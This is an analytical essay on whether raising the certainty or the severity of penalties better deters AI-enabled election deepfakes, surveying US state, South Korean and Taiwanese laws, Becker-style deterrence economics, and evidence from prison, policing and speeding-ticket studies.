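# Certainty versus severity of penalties in deterring AI-enabled election manipulation

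## AI-enabled election manipulation and the penalties against it

AI-enabled election manipulation is the use of AI-made or AI-altered text, images, audio or video to mislead voters about a candidate, an official or the vote itself. Most of the law concerns election deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos, made or altered with AI, that falsely depict a candidate, official or election event. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) point out in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* that impersonation and lies about polling dates are much older than AI. However, anyone with a phone can now make a convincing fake for almost no money.

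Legislatures have mostly responded to AI-enabled election manipulation with penalties. California and Texas passed the first American election-deepfake laws in 2019, and most of the other states followed in 2024 or later, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). The penalties range from small civil fines to years in prison and, in some places, loss of office.

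Some AI-generated election material fabricates a candidate's words. In August 2026 Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, posted a video in which an AI-generated Rebecca Cooke, his Democratic opponent, announced that she wanted to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". Cooke never said this, as Walker (2026) reports in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*. Other material fabricates a candidate's conduct. The campaign of Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor of Texas, ran ads showing his opponent at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". A spokesperson called the ads obvious parody, and much of the legal trouble in this field comes from the difficulty of distinguishing parody from deception.

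Fake evidence of fraud targets the vote count rather than a candidate. According to the Los Angeles County registrar, people used AI during California's June 2026 primary to alter public footage of ballot counting to support claims of cheating. Powers Gardner and Cleland write that election officials now worry more about such fakes than about a fake candidate ad.

Some messages misdirect voters by giving a wrong voting date or place, or a false reason to stay at home. The standard example is the January 2024 robocalls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to skip the primary.

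### Who does it, and what they stand to lose

A penalty works on a person through what it can take away, so it helps to sort offenders by their stakes.

Campaigns and their funders want to win office, or to put an ally there. They also have the most to lose in court, including a seat, a reputation, money and donors who may dislike the publicity. They are usually easy to identify, since the candidate often posts the material personally or the campaign pays for the airtime. Some plainly do not feel threatened. When Cooke's lawyers sent Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter, he replied with an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist". By early September 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 American political ads from that election cycle made or enhanced with AI. They accounted for nearly $80 million in spending, and about seven in ten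 carried no AI label. Not all of those ads were deceptive and many broke no law, so the figure shows how common the practice has become but is a poor guide to the number of offences. Some countries do prosecute winning candidates. The Korea Daily's *Election Law Violations* (2026) reports that South Korean prosecutors indicted 1,947 people over the June 2026 local elections, for election offences of all kinds, and that 138 of them were winners.

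Hired consultants, such as the one behind the Biden robocalls, work for a fee and the prospect of future contracts. They have less money than a campaign's backers, but their careers depend on clients' trust, and a conviction could presumably end them. However, a reputation for ruthless work may attract some clients.

Anonymous partisans earn little or nothing from election manipulation. They want their side to win, and perhaps an audience. South Korea's election commission filed its first complaint over deepfake electioneering in May 2025. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*, the complaint alleged that ten videos, posted on YouTube channels with large followings, used AI-generated newsreaders to promote some candidates and attack others. A criminal record and a fine of several months' pay are severe penalties for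 a private citizen, but the partisan knows they can be imposed only if somebody connects the account to a name.

Foreign operations serve a government or its contractors. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated news stories, under the bylines of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, treats the case as a warning for the American vote, although the stories went to outlets in many countries. The operatives risked losing their accounts and their cover, but the threat of prison in Louisiana does little to deter people who never intend to go there.

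### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence occurs when a person refrains from an offence for fear of the sanction. General deterrence is the effect of a threatened sanction on people who have not been punished, as when a regulator fines one consultant for a cloned-voice call and others in the trade decide against making such calls. Specific deterrence is the effect of a sanction on the later conduct of the person who received it, as when the fined consultant makes no such calls in the next election. Election law relies heavily on general deterrence, since the same people do not necessarily take part in every election.

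Three properties of a sanction matter. Certainty is the probability that an offence leads to a sanction at all. For an election deepfake it is the product of four probabilities:

- detection: somebody notices the material and recognises it as fake;
- attribution: somebody identifies the person or organisation behind it, which is a separate job from showing that it is synthetic;
- pursuit: a prosecutor, regulator or injured candidate brings a case;
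- liability: a court or agency finds against the offender.

Certainty falls quickly because the four probabilities multiply. If each step succeeds half the time, one offence in sixteen ends in a sanction. Would-be offenders do not know the true figure, so they act on perceived risk, their own estimate of the chance, which may be far too high or far too low.

Severity is how harsh a sanction is for the offender once a court or agency imposes it. Statutory severity is the penalty the law allows, and actual severity is the penalty the offender bears, which can be far lighter. Violating a statute that allows five years in prison may in practice lead to a modest fine.

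Celerity is how soon the penalty follows the offence. Unlike ordinary crime, election manipulation has a natural deadline for enforcement, because a judgment after polling day cannot undo the manipulation's effect on votes already cast.

### The law in late 2026

The United States has no federal standard for election deepfakes, so for now states set their own rules. *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (Curi and Deehan, 2026) reports that before the November midterms, House Democrats planned to push a bill in 2027 if they regained power. In June 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with an election-deepfake law. Twenty-eight have disclosure laws, which allow deepfakes that carry a prescribed label. California requires political committees to write "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence" (WashU Law, *Political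 Media*). The other three, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, prohibit certain deepfakes even with a label.

Curi and Deehan count 29 of the 31 as in effect, because courts struck down laws in California and Hawaii on free-speech grounds. The struck-down California law, AB 2839, covered "materially deceptive" content from 120 days before an election to 60 days after it and let almost any recipient sue. A federal court found that it also covered parody and satire. California has appealed.

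Other trackers give slightly different totals. Ryan (2026), in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, gives the July count by Ballotpedia, a non-profit encyclopedia of American politics: 33 states have enacted such laws, four of them prohibitions with no exception for labeled content. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, the advocacy group's bill-by-bill list, last updated on June 15, also shows an enacted bill in 33 states, but one of those is Massachusetts, whose provision lapsed in February 2025. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* matches the figure of 31 but adds Oregon to the prohibiting states. The differences seem to come from lapsed and borderline statutes, and they do not affect the argument about deterrence.

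The June count appears to have held. Walker still reported about 31 states in October, and Powers Gardner and Cleland reported 31 on election day in November. Illinois lawmakers folded a deepfake provision into a larger elections bill in May, but the two election bills they went on to pass dealt with voter registration in schools and a task force on ranked-choice voting, according to Ballotpedia's *Illinois lawmakers require school districts to provide voter registration opportunities* (2026). Two Massachusetts bills had passed the House but were still waiting in the Senate in late August. The one development that could matter is a Pennsylvania law on AI in advertising, which passed in October, according to WPXI's *Law requiring advertisers to disclose when they are using AI passes* (2026). It would count only if it covers political advertising, and Public Citizen already lists the state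 because of a 2025 act.

State laws differ in ways that affect the certainty of punishment. Most of those with a time limit apply only in the 90 days before an election, but Texas's applies for only 30 days, and Maryland's ban runs all year. In most states the candidate depicted in a deepfake can sue whoever paid for it, while in Maryland only the state can enforce the law, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Louisiana's June 2026 act leaves enforcement largely to local district attorneys and excludes candidates for federal office, so a fabricated video of a congressional candidate needs no label there. Maryland's prosecutors must show that the accused acted knowingly or recklessly, with a purpose such as influencing how people vote. They must also show actual or intended harm, which the law does not define, to a voter, a potential voter or a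 ballot petition. Each extra requirement protects legitimate speech but also lowers the chance of a conviction.

South Korea has gone much further. Article 82-8 of its Public Official Election Act, added in December 2023, bans making, editing, distributing, screening or posting realistic AI-made sound, images or video for election campaigning from 90 days before the vote until election day. The ban applies even if the content is true, labelled or made with the consent of the person shown, so prosecutors do not have to prove falsehood. Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) argues that the ban is too broad because it covers satire and truthful reconstructions as well as lies. Before the 2025 presidential election, the election commission warned that a voter who posted a cloned voice of a favoured candidate with a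 few words of support would commit the offence, as the legal newspaper 한국법률일보 reported in *6·3 제21대 대통령선거에서 지지하는 예비후보자의 딥보이스 음성 또는 딥페이크 이미지를 제작해*.

Taiwan instead applies a general offence of spreading election falsehoods, whatever the medium. 最高檢察署's *AI生成或深度偽造（Deepfake）影音、圖片、文字妨害選舉公正性案例研究* (2023), a case study by the Supreme Prosecutors Office, lists that offence first among the criminal provisions that AI-made disinformation may violate. The prosecutor has to show that the accused intended to get a candidate elected or defeated, and that the falsehood could harm the public or another person.

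| Jurisdiction | Conduct | Maximum penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No election-deepfake standard | None specific to deepfakes | Walker |
| Louisiana | Unlabelled deepfake ad about a state or local candidate that damages the candidate's reputation or deceives voters | $2,000 fine, two years in prison, or both | Kansas Press Association |
| Louisiana | Campaign call with an undisclosed AI copy of a public figure's voice | Civil fine of $2,500, then $5,000 for later violations | Kansas Press Association |
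| Maryland | Deceptive election deepfake, labelled or not | $5,000 fine, five years in prison, or both | Kansas Press Association |
| South Korea | Any realistic AI-made campaign material in the last 90 days | Seven years in prison, or a fine of 10 to 50 million won | Open Net Korea |
| Taiwan | Spreading election falsehoods by any medium (general offence) | Five years in prison | 最高檢察署 |

South Korea's minimum fine, very roughly $7,000, is higher than the maximum fine in either American state. Yet before the June 2026 local elections, the country's election commission had requested the deletion of 8,832 deepfake-related posts, while the authorities had made two criminal complaints, according to *Deepfakes, real votes*.

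A legislature that wants to deter more people from AI-enabled election manipulation can raise the penalty or the chance that an offender incurs one. The question is which would deter more people. A longer maximum sentence takes one amendment and costs almost nothing until a judge sends somebody to prison. A higher chance of punishment requires paying investigators, forensic analysts and prosecutors every year, including those without an election. If the threat of a heavier sentence accounts for most of the deterrence, that money is better spent elsewhere. If the chance of being caught accounts for most of it, raising the maximum sentence alone will achieve very little.

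## The expected penalty and what theory says about its two parts

The usual way to compare certainty with severity comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which argued that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders have ordinary motives but face different costs and benefits from other people. Becker assumed that a higher chance of punishment, or a heavier punishment, makes an offence less attractive, but not that offenders know the exact odds or calculate quickly.

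The basic version uses three quantities. The gain, b, is what the offence is worth to the offender. It includes satisfaction as well as money, so an anonymous partisan who earns nothing from a fake video can still gain from it. The certainty of punishment is p. Its severity, F, is the sum of money whose loss would hurt the offender as much as the punishment does. For a fine, F is the amount of the fine. For a prison term, F is the lost earnings plus the value the offender places on the lost freedom, so the same sentence usually means a larger F for a high earner.

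Multiplying p by F gives the expected penalty, which is the average loss per offence if somebody committed the same offence many times. A risk-neutral offender, meaning one who cares only about averages, offends when

b > pF

and the fine that just deters this person is therefore F = b/p.

Suppose a consultant collects $100,000 for a misleading robocall. If one such call in a hundred leads to a sanction, the fine must be at least $10 million to deter the consultant. The minimum falls to $1.6 million if one call in sixteen leads to a sanction, $1 million if one in ten does, and $200,000 if one in two does.

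Regulators often use a similar rule that starts from the harm. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) set the penalty at the harm divided by the probability of a sanction, so that an offender goes ahead only if the gain is larger than the harm. This is reasonable for double parking, but few people would want to count a campaign's gain from deceiving voters as a benefit. Polinsky and Shavell note that excluding such gains when weighing benefits against harms strengthens the case for both higher sanctions and more detection.

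The $100,000 example also assumes that the consultant keeps the fee, but courts often take the gain back. *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2011) accounts for this by splitting F into the forfeited gain and an additional fine. At 50% certainty, the break-even loss of $200,000 then consists of the $100,000 fee and a $100,000 fine. This gives certainty a small advantage even with a risk-neutral offender. Raising certainty by a tenth, to 55%, increases the expected loss from $100,000 to $110,000, while raising the fine by a tenth increases it only to $105,000, because the forfeited fee stays the same. The advantage nearly vanishes at 1% certainty, where the fine makes up almost all of the $10 million loss.

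### Attitudes to risk

Without forfeiture, a risk-neutral offender responds equally to equal percentage rises in p and F, since both raise the product pF by the same amount. People who dislike or enjoy risk respond differently. Economists describe their preferences with a utility function, which converts wealth into a score for how well off a person feels. For a risk-averse person the function is concave, meaning each extra dollar adds less than the one before and each dollar lost hurts more than the one before. For a risk-seeking person it is convex, so each extra dollar adds more.

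A hypothetical consultant has $900,000 without the robocall and $1 million with it, before any penalty. The law imposes a $640,000 penalty with a probability of 8%. A legislature is considering raising either the probability or the penalty by half, to 12% or $960,000. Either reform would raise the expected penalty from $51,200 to $76,800. In the table, the risk-averse person's utility is the square root of wealth, and the risk-seeking person's is the square of wealth measured in hundreds of thousands of dollars.

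| Choice | Average wealth (risk-neutral) | Average utility (risk-averse) | Average utility (risk-seeking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no call | $900,000 | 949 | 81.0 |
| Make the call: 8% chance of losing $640,000 | $948,800 | 968 | 93.0 |
| Make the call: 12% chance of losing $640,000 | $923,200 | 952 | 89.6 |
| Make the call: 8% chance of losing $960,000 | $923,200 | 936 | 92.0 |

The figure of 968 comes from a 92% chance of keeping $1 million, whose square root is 1,000, and an 8% chance of ending with $360,000, whose square root is 600. The other figures work the same way. The risk-neutral consultant makes the call under all three regimes, since even the higher expected penalty of $76,800 is less than the $100,000 fee. The risk-averse consultant makes it under the original law and after the rise in certainty (952, against 949 for not calling), but not after the rise in severity (936).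 The risk-seeking consultant makes it under all three, but the rise in certainty reduces its appeal more than the rise in severity does.

Becker proved the general result and then used it to infer offenders' attitude to risk. Experienced judges and lawyers had long held that certainty matters more than severity, and he quotes the British lawyer Lord Shawcross, who thought detection "far more important than severity of punishment". Becker reasoned that if they are right, offenders must on balance like risk, at least at the levels of punishment they face. But this infers the taste for risk from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, so the inference depends on the assumption that nothing else makes certainty more effective.

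The type of penalty may matter too. Polinsky and Shavell consider it plausible that the same person is risk-averse about money and risk-seeking about prison. Much of the disgrace of prison comes with the first days inside, and people care less about years that are far off, so a second year is less of a burden than the first. If so, raising a fine deters more than an equal percentage rise in certainty, but lengthening a prison term deters less. This complicates the choice between severity and certainty for laws such as Maryland's, which carry both fines and prison terms.

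### The case for high fines and few investigations

So far the model covers how offenders respond but not what each option costs the public. Raising certainty is expensive, whereas a fine, apart from the cost of collecting it, only moves money from the offender to the treasury, so Becker put its cost to society at about zero. A state could sanction one robocall in two and fine each offender $200,000, or sanction one in a hundred and fine each offender $10 million. Both policies deter a risk-neutral consultant equally, but the second needs far fewer investigators. The same reasoning always favours a higher fine and a lower probability, and the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm summed up its limit as "hang offenders with probability zero".

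Becker recommended that policy only under certain conditions. If offenders like risk, as he thought the evidence indicated, a cut in certainty weakens deterrence more than a matching rise in the fine restores it, and the cheapest policy then combines moderate certainty with a moderate fine. He still thought the reasoning behind the policy explained why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished harshly and caught few offenders. He attributed this to steady political pressure to keep police budgets low and make up for it with heavy sentences. A legislature that responds to deepfakes with a longer maximum sentence and no new investigators is under much the same pressure.

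Polinsky and Shavell think the argument applies in practice wherever fines are small. They cite American tax enforcement in 1995, when the IRS audited 1.7% of individual returns and the usual civil penalty was 20% of the underpayment. A dollar of unpaid tax therefore cost the taxpayer about two cents on average. In their view, governments could double many fines, spend less on enforcement and maintain the same level of deterrence.

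The argument needs several assumptions, and election deception puts a strain on most of them.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the highest useful fine equals the offender's wealth, because offenders cannot pay more than they have. Deterrence therefore requires a minimum level of certainty. If a consultant has $500,000, a $100,000 fee remains attractive unless the chance of being fined is at least 20%.

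Offenders also have to know the odds of being penalized, or at least not underestimate them badly. A $10 million fine with a 1% chance of being imposed deters only people who believe the chance is that high.

Courts must also avoid convicting the wrong people. Suppose that an author of lawful parody faces a 0.2% chance of the same $10 million fine, because a court might mistake the parody for deception. The expected cost of publishing the parody is then $20,000, which would silence most satirists. These errors also weaken deterrence, because a would-be deceiver who switches to lawful parody reduces the risk of a fine only from 1% to 0.2%, rather than to zero. To make up for this, the fine has to rise from $10 million to $12.5 million, which raises the satirist's expected cost to $25,000. With a $200,000 fine at 50% certainty, the same 0.2% error rate would give the satirist an expected cost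 of $400.

Heavy penalties can also make punishment less certain. Becker observed that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems excessive. Polinsky and Shavell add that high sanctions may lead offenders to put more effort into avoiding detection. An anonymous poster can respond to a longer prison term by hiding more carefully, which is much harder for a candidate on the ballot.

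### Why certainty may matter more than the model predicts

A taste for risk is one possible reason why certainty would deter more than severity. Other explanations do not require offenders to enjoy gambling.

A partisan who has never heard of a prosecution may treat a 1% chance of punishment as zero. Raising the penalty would not deter this person, but a few well-publicised cases might. Others may overestimate the odds. Someone who takes 1% for 10% will find a $1 million fine as frightening as the model says a $10 million fine should be. Dhami and al-Nowaihi tested Becker's argument for high fines under two newer theories of choice. In both, people do not weigh chances in strict proportion, and in one, losses also hurt more than equal gains please. The argument still held under both theories. Distorted odds therefore do not overturn it unless offenders ignore small chances altogether or one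 of its other assumptions fails.

People may give less weight to distant costs, which matters most for long prison terms. Suppose an offender gives each year in prison four-fifths as much weight as the year before. Five years then count as much as 3.4 years at full weight, and ten years as much as 4.5. Doubling the sentence from five years to ten therefore raises its deterrent weight by only about a third, whereas doubling the chance of receiving it doubles the expected penalty. Delay before the punishment starts has a related effect, which is important enough for elections to need separate treatment.

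Finally, some of the penalty for an offence begins when other people find out. In *Deterrence*, a review of the field, the criminologist Daniel Nagin points out that friends and family may condemn a person upon arrest, and that the person may lose social and economic standing, whatever the court does later. These informal penalties can far exceed the legal ones. Nagin therefore emphasises the certainty of apprehension more than the later steps. For an election deepfake, apprehension means detection and attribution.

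Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody publicly identifies the consultant as the source of the robocall, and that clients then withdraw $400,000 of work. Identification also brings a 50% chance of a $200,000 fine, so the expected cost of the call is 10% of $500,000, or $50,000. Doubling the fine raises this to $60,000, while doubling the chance of identification raises it to $100,000, which is enough to cancel the fee.

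This reasoning fits hired consultants and private citizens better than politicians who post fakes under their own names. Van Orden posted the Cooke video openly and mocked her lawyers' letter. Such an offender is already certain to be identified, and whatever disgrace that brings has evidently not deterred him. Deterrence can then be increased only by raising the chance of a legal finding or the size of the penalty.

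### Two parts that multiply

Some scholars think the emphasis on certainty has gone too far. The social philosopher Ernest van den Haag argued in his 1975 book *Punishing Criminals* that "neither certainty nor severity of punishment can substitute for the other". In *The Criminal Law as a Threat System*, Van Den Haag (1982) based this claim on the ordinary experience that people avoid dangers in proportion to how bad and how likely the injury is, mostly out of habit and without calculating. He also thought an unpredictable penalty was a weak threat. He compared it to a price of "anywhere up to $1000", set only after the purchase, which deters fewer buyers than a fixed price of $1,000 because buyers hope to pay less. Most penalties for election deepfakes are maximums of this kind, although South Korea also sets a minimum fine.

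*Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, by the political scientists Silvia Mendes and Michael McDonald, used van den Haag's point to criticize statistical studies of deterrence. In their example, the police arrest 40% of offenders, courts convict half of those arrested, and the average convict serves ten years, so the expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.5 × 10, or two years. If any of the three numbers is zero, so is the expected penalty. Yet many studies had estimated the effect of each number separately and added the effects, which implies that a ten-year sentence could deter people even if nobody were arrested. Mendes and McDonald reviewed 39 analyses in 33 studies. Of the 24 analyses that multiplied the parts, 15 found that severity reduced crime, while almost none of those that added them did.

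They also reanalysed 1970 figures for robbery, burglary and larceny in about 30 American states. Expected time in prison per offence was 1.8 months for robbery, six days for burglary and three days for larceny, and states where it was higher had less of each crime. One weakness is that the number of offences is used to calculate both the crime rate and, as a divisor, the expected penalty, which can produce a correlation by itself. Mendes and McDonald added a control for this and the result held. But the control cannot remove a wider problem that Nagin finds in the early comparisons between states generally. Such data cannot show whether punishment lowered crime or high crime strained the courts and lowered punishment. They also do not separate deterrence from the crimes prevented because offenders were in prison.

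The logical point holds regardless of the regressions, and Nagin accepts a version of it. He describes a randomised trial in which the imminent threat of even a short time in jail got people to pay overdue court fines. The researchers called the result "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin takes the name as a reminder that certainty deters only if something unpleasant follows, though it need not be harsh.

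Mendes's follow-up paper, *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects*, goes further and argues that certainty and severity deserve equal weight. She cites the economist Gordon Tullock, who asked why a criminal should care whether the threat is a 1-in-100 chance of one year in prison or a 1-in-1,000 chance of ten years. In her view, policymakers can ignore attitudes to risk because those belong to individuals and policy deals with whole populations. But a population's response is the sum of its members' responses, so if most would-be offenders ignore small chances or distant years, the total will reflect that. The two parts can multiply and still have unequal effects. For example, doubling one might cut offences by a fifth and doubling the other by a twentieth. Mendes does not want governments to shift money from police to prisons, and asks for a balance.

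Because the expected penalty is certainty multiplied by severity, whether to raise certainty or severity depends on where a country starts. An extra percentage point of certainty adds most when the penalty is already high, and an extra dollar of penalty adds most when punishment is already likely. With a $1 million penalty and 1% certainty, one more percentage point doubles the expected penalty, and so would another $1 million on the fine. With a $10,000 penalty and 50% certainty, better enforcement can at most double the expected penalty, to $10,000, which is far less than a $100,000 gain from manipulation.

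Van den Haag used the same logic to explain why the classical reformers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham stressed certainty. Eighteenth-century penalties were savage and haphazard, so the system lacked certainty. Bentham also advised that the less certain a punishment is, the more severe it should be. Becker replied that this advice is right only when certainty is fixed. A government that can choose both certainty and severity will often raise them together for more harmful offences, because greater harm justifies spending more on each.

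Penalties for election deepfakes vary widely. Louisiana's fine for a first cloned-voice call is $2,500, so a deception worth $100,000 would still be well worthwhile even if the law were perfectly enforced. South Korea already allows prison terms of seven years, and a longer term would do little to deter anyone who doesn't expect to be prosecuted.

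## Evidence from crime and traffic enforcement

The certainty principle is the finding that raising the chance of punishment deters more than making the punishment heavier. Nagin confines it to the certainty of apprehension because nearly all the evidence concerns that step. People offend less when they think they will be caught. Few researchers have tested whether a higher chance of being prosecuted, convicted or imprisoned once caught also deters them. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work from the US Justice Department's research agency, reports no evidence that a higher likelihood of conviction or imprisonment adds to deterrence. Nagin makes the weaker claim that the research doesn't address policies of mandatory imprisonment.

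The research therefore bears on the detection and attribution of election deepfakes, and hardly at all on pursuit and liability. It is of little use for a politician like Van Orden, whom nobody needed to track down. It may not apply well even to anonymous offenders, because most of it is about police whom would-be offenders can see. No police are present when a consultant clones a voice, and investigators usually start work only after the recording has reached voters.

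### Longer prison sentences

Much of the older research on prison provides little evidence about severity. Nagin discounts both the early comparisons between states and a second group of studies, from the 1990s onwards, that related crime rates to the number of prisoners per head. The prison population depends both on how many people courts send to prison and on how long they stay, so a link between prisoners and crime cannot show which mattered. Nagin relies instead on five later studies.

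The strongest evidence for severity among the five concerns California's "three strikes" law, under which a third conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared two groups of people who had stood trial for a second "strike" offence, meaning one of certain serious or violent felonies. Courts convicted one group of the strike and the other of a lesser felony, so only the first group faced the third-strike sentence next time. The groups were similar in age, race and time served. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the group with two strikes, so the threat deterred crime. However, Helland and Tabarrok calculated that the cost of imprisoning third-strikers probably far exceeded the value of the crimes avoided.

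Citywide figures are less encouraging. Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis, in *"Striking Out" as Crime Reduction Policy*, followed 188 American cities from 1980 to 2000 and found that three-strikes laws were associated with higher homicide rates. One possible reason is that someone who already faces 25 years for a robbery has little more to lose by killing the witness. Comparisons between cities cannot rule out other explanations, since states do not adopt such laws at random.

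The remaining studies of long sentences found no deterrent effect. Project Exile in Richmond, Virginia, sent gun offenders with a felony record to federal court, where they faced much longer sentences than under state law. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig compared homicide arrests of adults and juveniles in the city, and compared Richmond's gun homicides with those of cities that had followed a similar trend. Neither comparison showed any apparent effect.

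David Lee and Justin McCrary used the fact that young offenders in Florida move from juvenile to adult courts on their eighteenth birthday. If harsher treatment deters, offending should drop abruptly at that age. They estimated a very small drop that was far from statistically significant. Randi Hjalmarsson used a national survey of young Americans to check whether young men notice the change. When they reached the age of majority, their estimate of the chance of going to jail for car theft rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing evidence that they then offended less. Her result is a problem for a broad version of the certainty principle, because the perceived probability of a sanction rose. It fits the narrow version, which concerns only the chance of being caught, since reaching the age of majority doesn't make a car thief easier to catch.

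*The Miracle of the Cells* (Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, 2008) describes a fine-payment trial among people on probation in New Jersey. Those threatened with jail were very likely to be jailed if they did not pay. Nagin notes that the trial concerned unpaid debts rather than new crimes, but he thinks it shows that short sentences can deter people who are prone to crime.

Nagin combines the five into a curve relating sentence length to the crime rate. He thinks crime falls steeply at first as sentences lengthen and then levels off, so that going from no jail to a few weeks matters a great deal, while going from ten years to fifteen changes almost nothing. A ten-year sentence could have the same total deterrent effect as it would if every extra year deterred equally. But legislators rarely choose between ten years and no punishment. They choose whether to add five more, which on Nagin's curve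 would deter very little additional crime.

Roodman (2017), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, reached a similar view after a more sceptical reading. He reviewed about three dozen of the more credible studies and obtained or rebuilt the data for eight. He found significant methodological problems in seven of the eight and came to a substantially different interpretation of four. He concluded that tougher sentences hardly deter crime, and that prison tends to offset the crime it prevents while people are locked up by making them more likely to offend after release. He describes the estimate as uncertain. The problems in the seven studies also made him doubt the ones he could not check, which is a reason for caution about any single figure above, including the 20%.

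South Korea's seven-year maximum for election deepfakes is in the range where longer sentences add less and less deterrence. Louisiana's $2,500 fine is near the low end of the severity scale, where the prison studies provide little evidence.

### Police numbers and visible patrols

Evidence that more policing reduces crime is much more consistent. Cities with more crime hire more police, which makes the effect hard to measure, so Nagin puts most trust in cases where police presence changed abruptly for an unrelated reason. One is Washington, D.C., in 2002 and 2003, when the national terror alert rose from "elevated" to "high" and back four times. Police presence around the Mall reportedly increased by about half during the high alerts, and crime there fell by a statistically significant amount. In Cincinnati, officers made fewer arrests for minor offences after a police shooting and riots,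 and crime rose substantially.

Where the officers go matters as well as how many there are. In Minneapolis, half of all calls to the police came from 3% of addresses and intersections. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd ran a randomised experiment that roughly doubled patrols at some of these "hot spots" and left patrols at others unchanged. Crime calls fell by 6% to 13%. A later review of nine such evaluations found significant reductions in seven, with no sign that much crime had moved nearby.

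Nagin distinguishes between police as sentinels, whose presence where a crime might happen discourages people from committing it, and police as apprehension agents, who find offenders afterwards. He thinks the sentinel role accounts for most of the deterrence. Studies found that rapid response to emergency calls did not improve the chance of catching anyone, probably because most people call well after the offender has left. Nagin also doubts that better investigation raises the risk of being caught by much.

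The evidence from hot-spot policing may transfer poorly to election deepfakes, because investigators of a deepfake nearly always act as apprehension agents, who pursue offenders after the offence. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected because police patrols had never done much to deter it. Election deception resembles fraud more than robbery, so adding investigators may deter it less than the hot-spot figures suggest.

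An online platform that checks political ads before they run might be closer to a sentinel. This would be a different policy from hiring prosecutors, and it would work partly by blocking manipulation rather than punishing it.

### What offenders believe

Police presence deters by changing perceived risk, which surveys can measure directly. Researchers ask people how likely they think they are to be caught for an offence, then compare the answers with what the same people say they have done or intend to do. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review written for a US defence project, Tyler (2024) ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last as deterrents.

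Tyler, however, is sceptical even about certainty. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. He cites an estimate by the criminologist Raymond Paternoster that a risk below about 30% has little or no effect on behaviour. If a similar threshold applied to election deepfakes, detection and attribution would each have to succeed about 55% of the time before the risk of identification influenced would-be offenders, assuming they knew the odds. If they feared a sanction rather than identification, each of the four steps would have to succeed about 74% of the time. Paternoster's figure is rough and comes from ordinary offences, but it suggests that raising the chance of a sanction from 1% to 5% might achieve nothing.

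Publicity can raise the perceived risk of punishment for much less money than enforcement, but the effect is temporary. When the authorities publicised a crackdown on drunk driving, offences fell, then rose again once people realised that the chance of being stopped was still low. This may matter less in an election season, because a well-publicised prosecution in September has to deter people only until November. It would still be a problem if the same prosecution had to deter people again two years later.

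Tyler also writes that deterrence works better for offences with an economic motive than for expressive ones or those committed in the heat of the moment. By that reasoning, a paid consultant should be easier to deter than a furious partisan.

### Speeding tickets

Road traffic data, unlike burglary data, let researchers study the effect of being caught separately from the effect of the size of the fine. This is because cameras record all drivers, including those who obey the law, and fines rise at exact speeds.

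The most informative study is Dušek and Traxler's *Learning from Law Enforcement* (2020), which uses records of 26 million trips by over 1.3 million cars in Říčany, a town outside Prague. The police sent a ticket only if a car was at least 14 km/h over the limit, a threshold they never announced. The fine was about $39, or about $82 if the cameras measured the car at 23 km/h or more over the limit. A driver at 14.2 km/h over is much like one at 13.8 who got no ticket, so a difference in how they drive later is presumably due to the ticket. Dušek and Traxler made the same comparison at 23 km/h, where both drivers get a ticket but one pays more than twice as much.

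The ticket reduced the share of trips above the speed limit by about a third, from 30% to 20%, and the rate of offences serious enough for another ticket by 70%. The effect appeared immediately and had not faded two years later. Drivers also slowed down in other camera zones, and Dušek and Traxler found no sign that they compensated by speeding elsewhere. The higher fine had no statistically significant additional effect on average, but it did have one on trips where conditions favoured fast driving.

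Dušek and Traxler explain this by what drivers learn from a ticket. Drivers who get one conclude, crudely, that speeding there gets punished, and they stop speeding rather than work out the precise threshold and drive at 13 km/h over the limit. This leaves little speeding for a bigger fine to prevent.

Two features of the study limit its support for the certainty principle. First, fines did not rise for repeat offenders and every driver faced the same real chance of a ticket, so only a driver's experience of punishment changed. This is specific deterrence through perceived risk, and it doesn't show how drivers without a ticket would respond if the police installed more cameras. Second, the test of higher fines was much weaker, with about 16,000 cars against 225,000 for the test of tickets. Its estimates all pointed towards less speeding, some by a fair amount, so the study cannot rule out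 a modest effect of higher fines.

*Police Discretion and Public Safety* (Goncalves and Mello, 2025) used nearly 1.7 million speeding citations from Florida and found that higher fines reduced reoffending. The fine jumps by $75 at ten miles per hour over the limit, and some officers routinely write down nine as a favour while others almost never do. Similar drivers on the same roads therefore get different fines depending on who stops them. Drivers given the harsher fine, which was about $125 higher, were 1.6 percentage points less likely to commit another traffic offence in the following year. Doubling a fine would cut repeat speeding by about 13%. The effect faded after a year.

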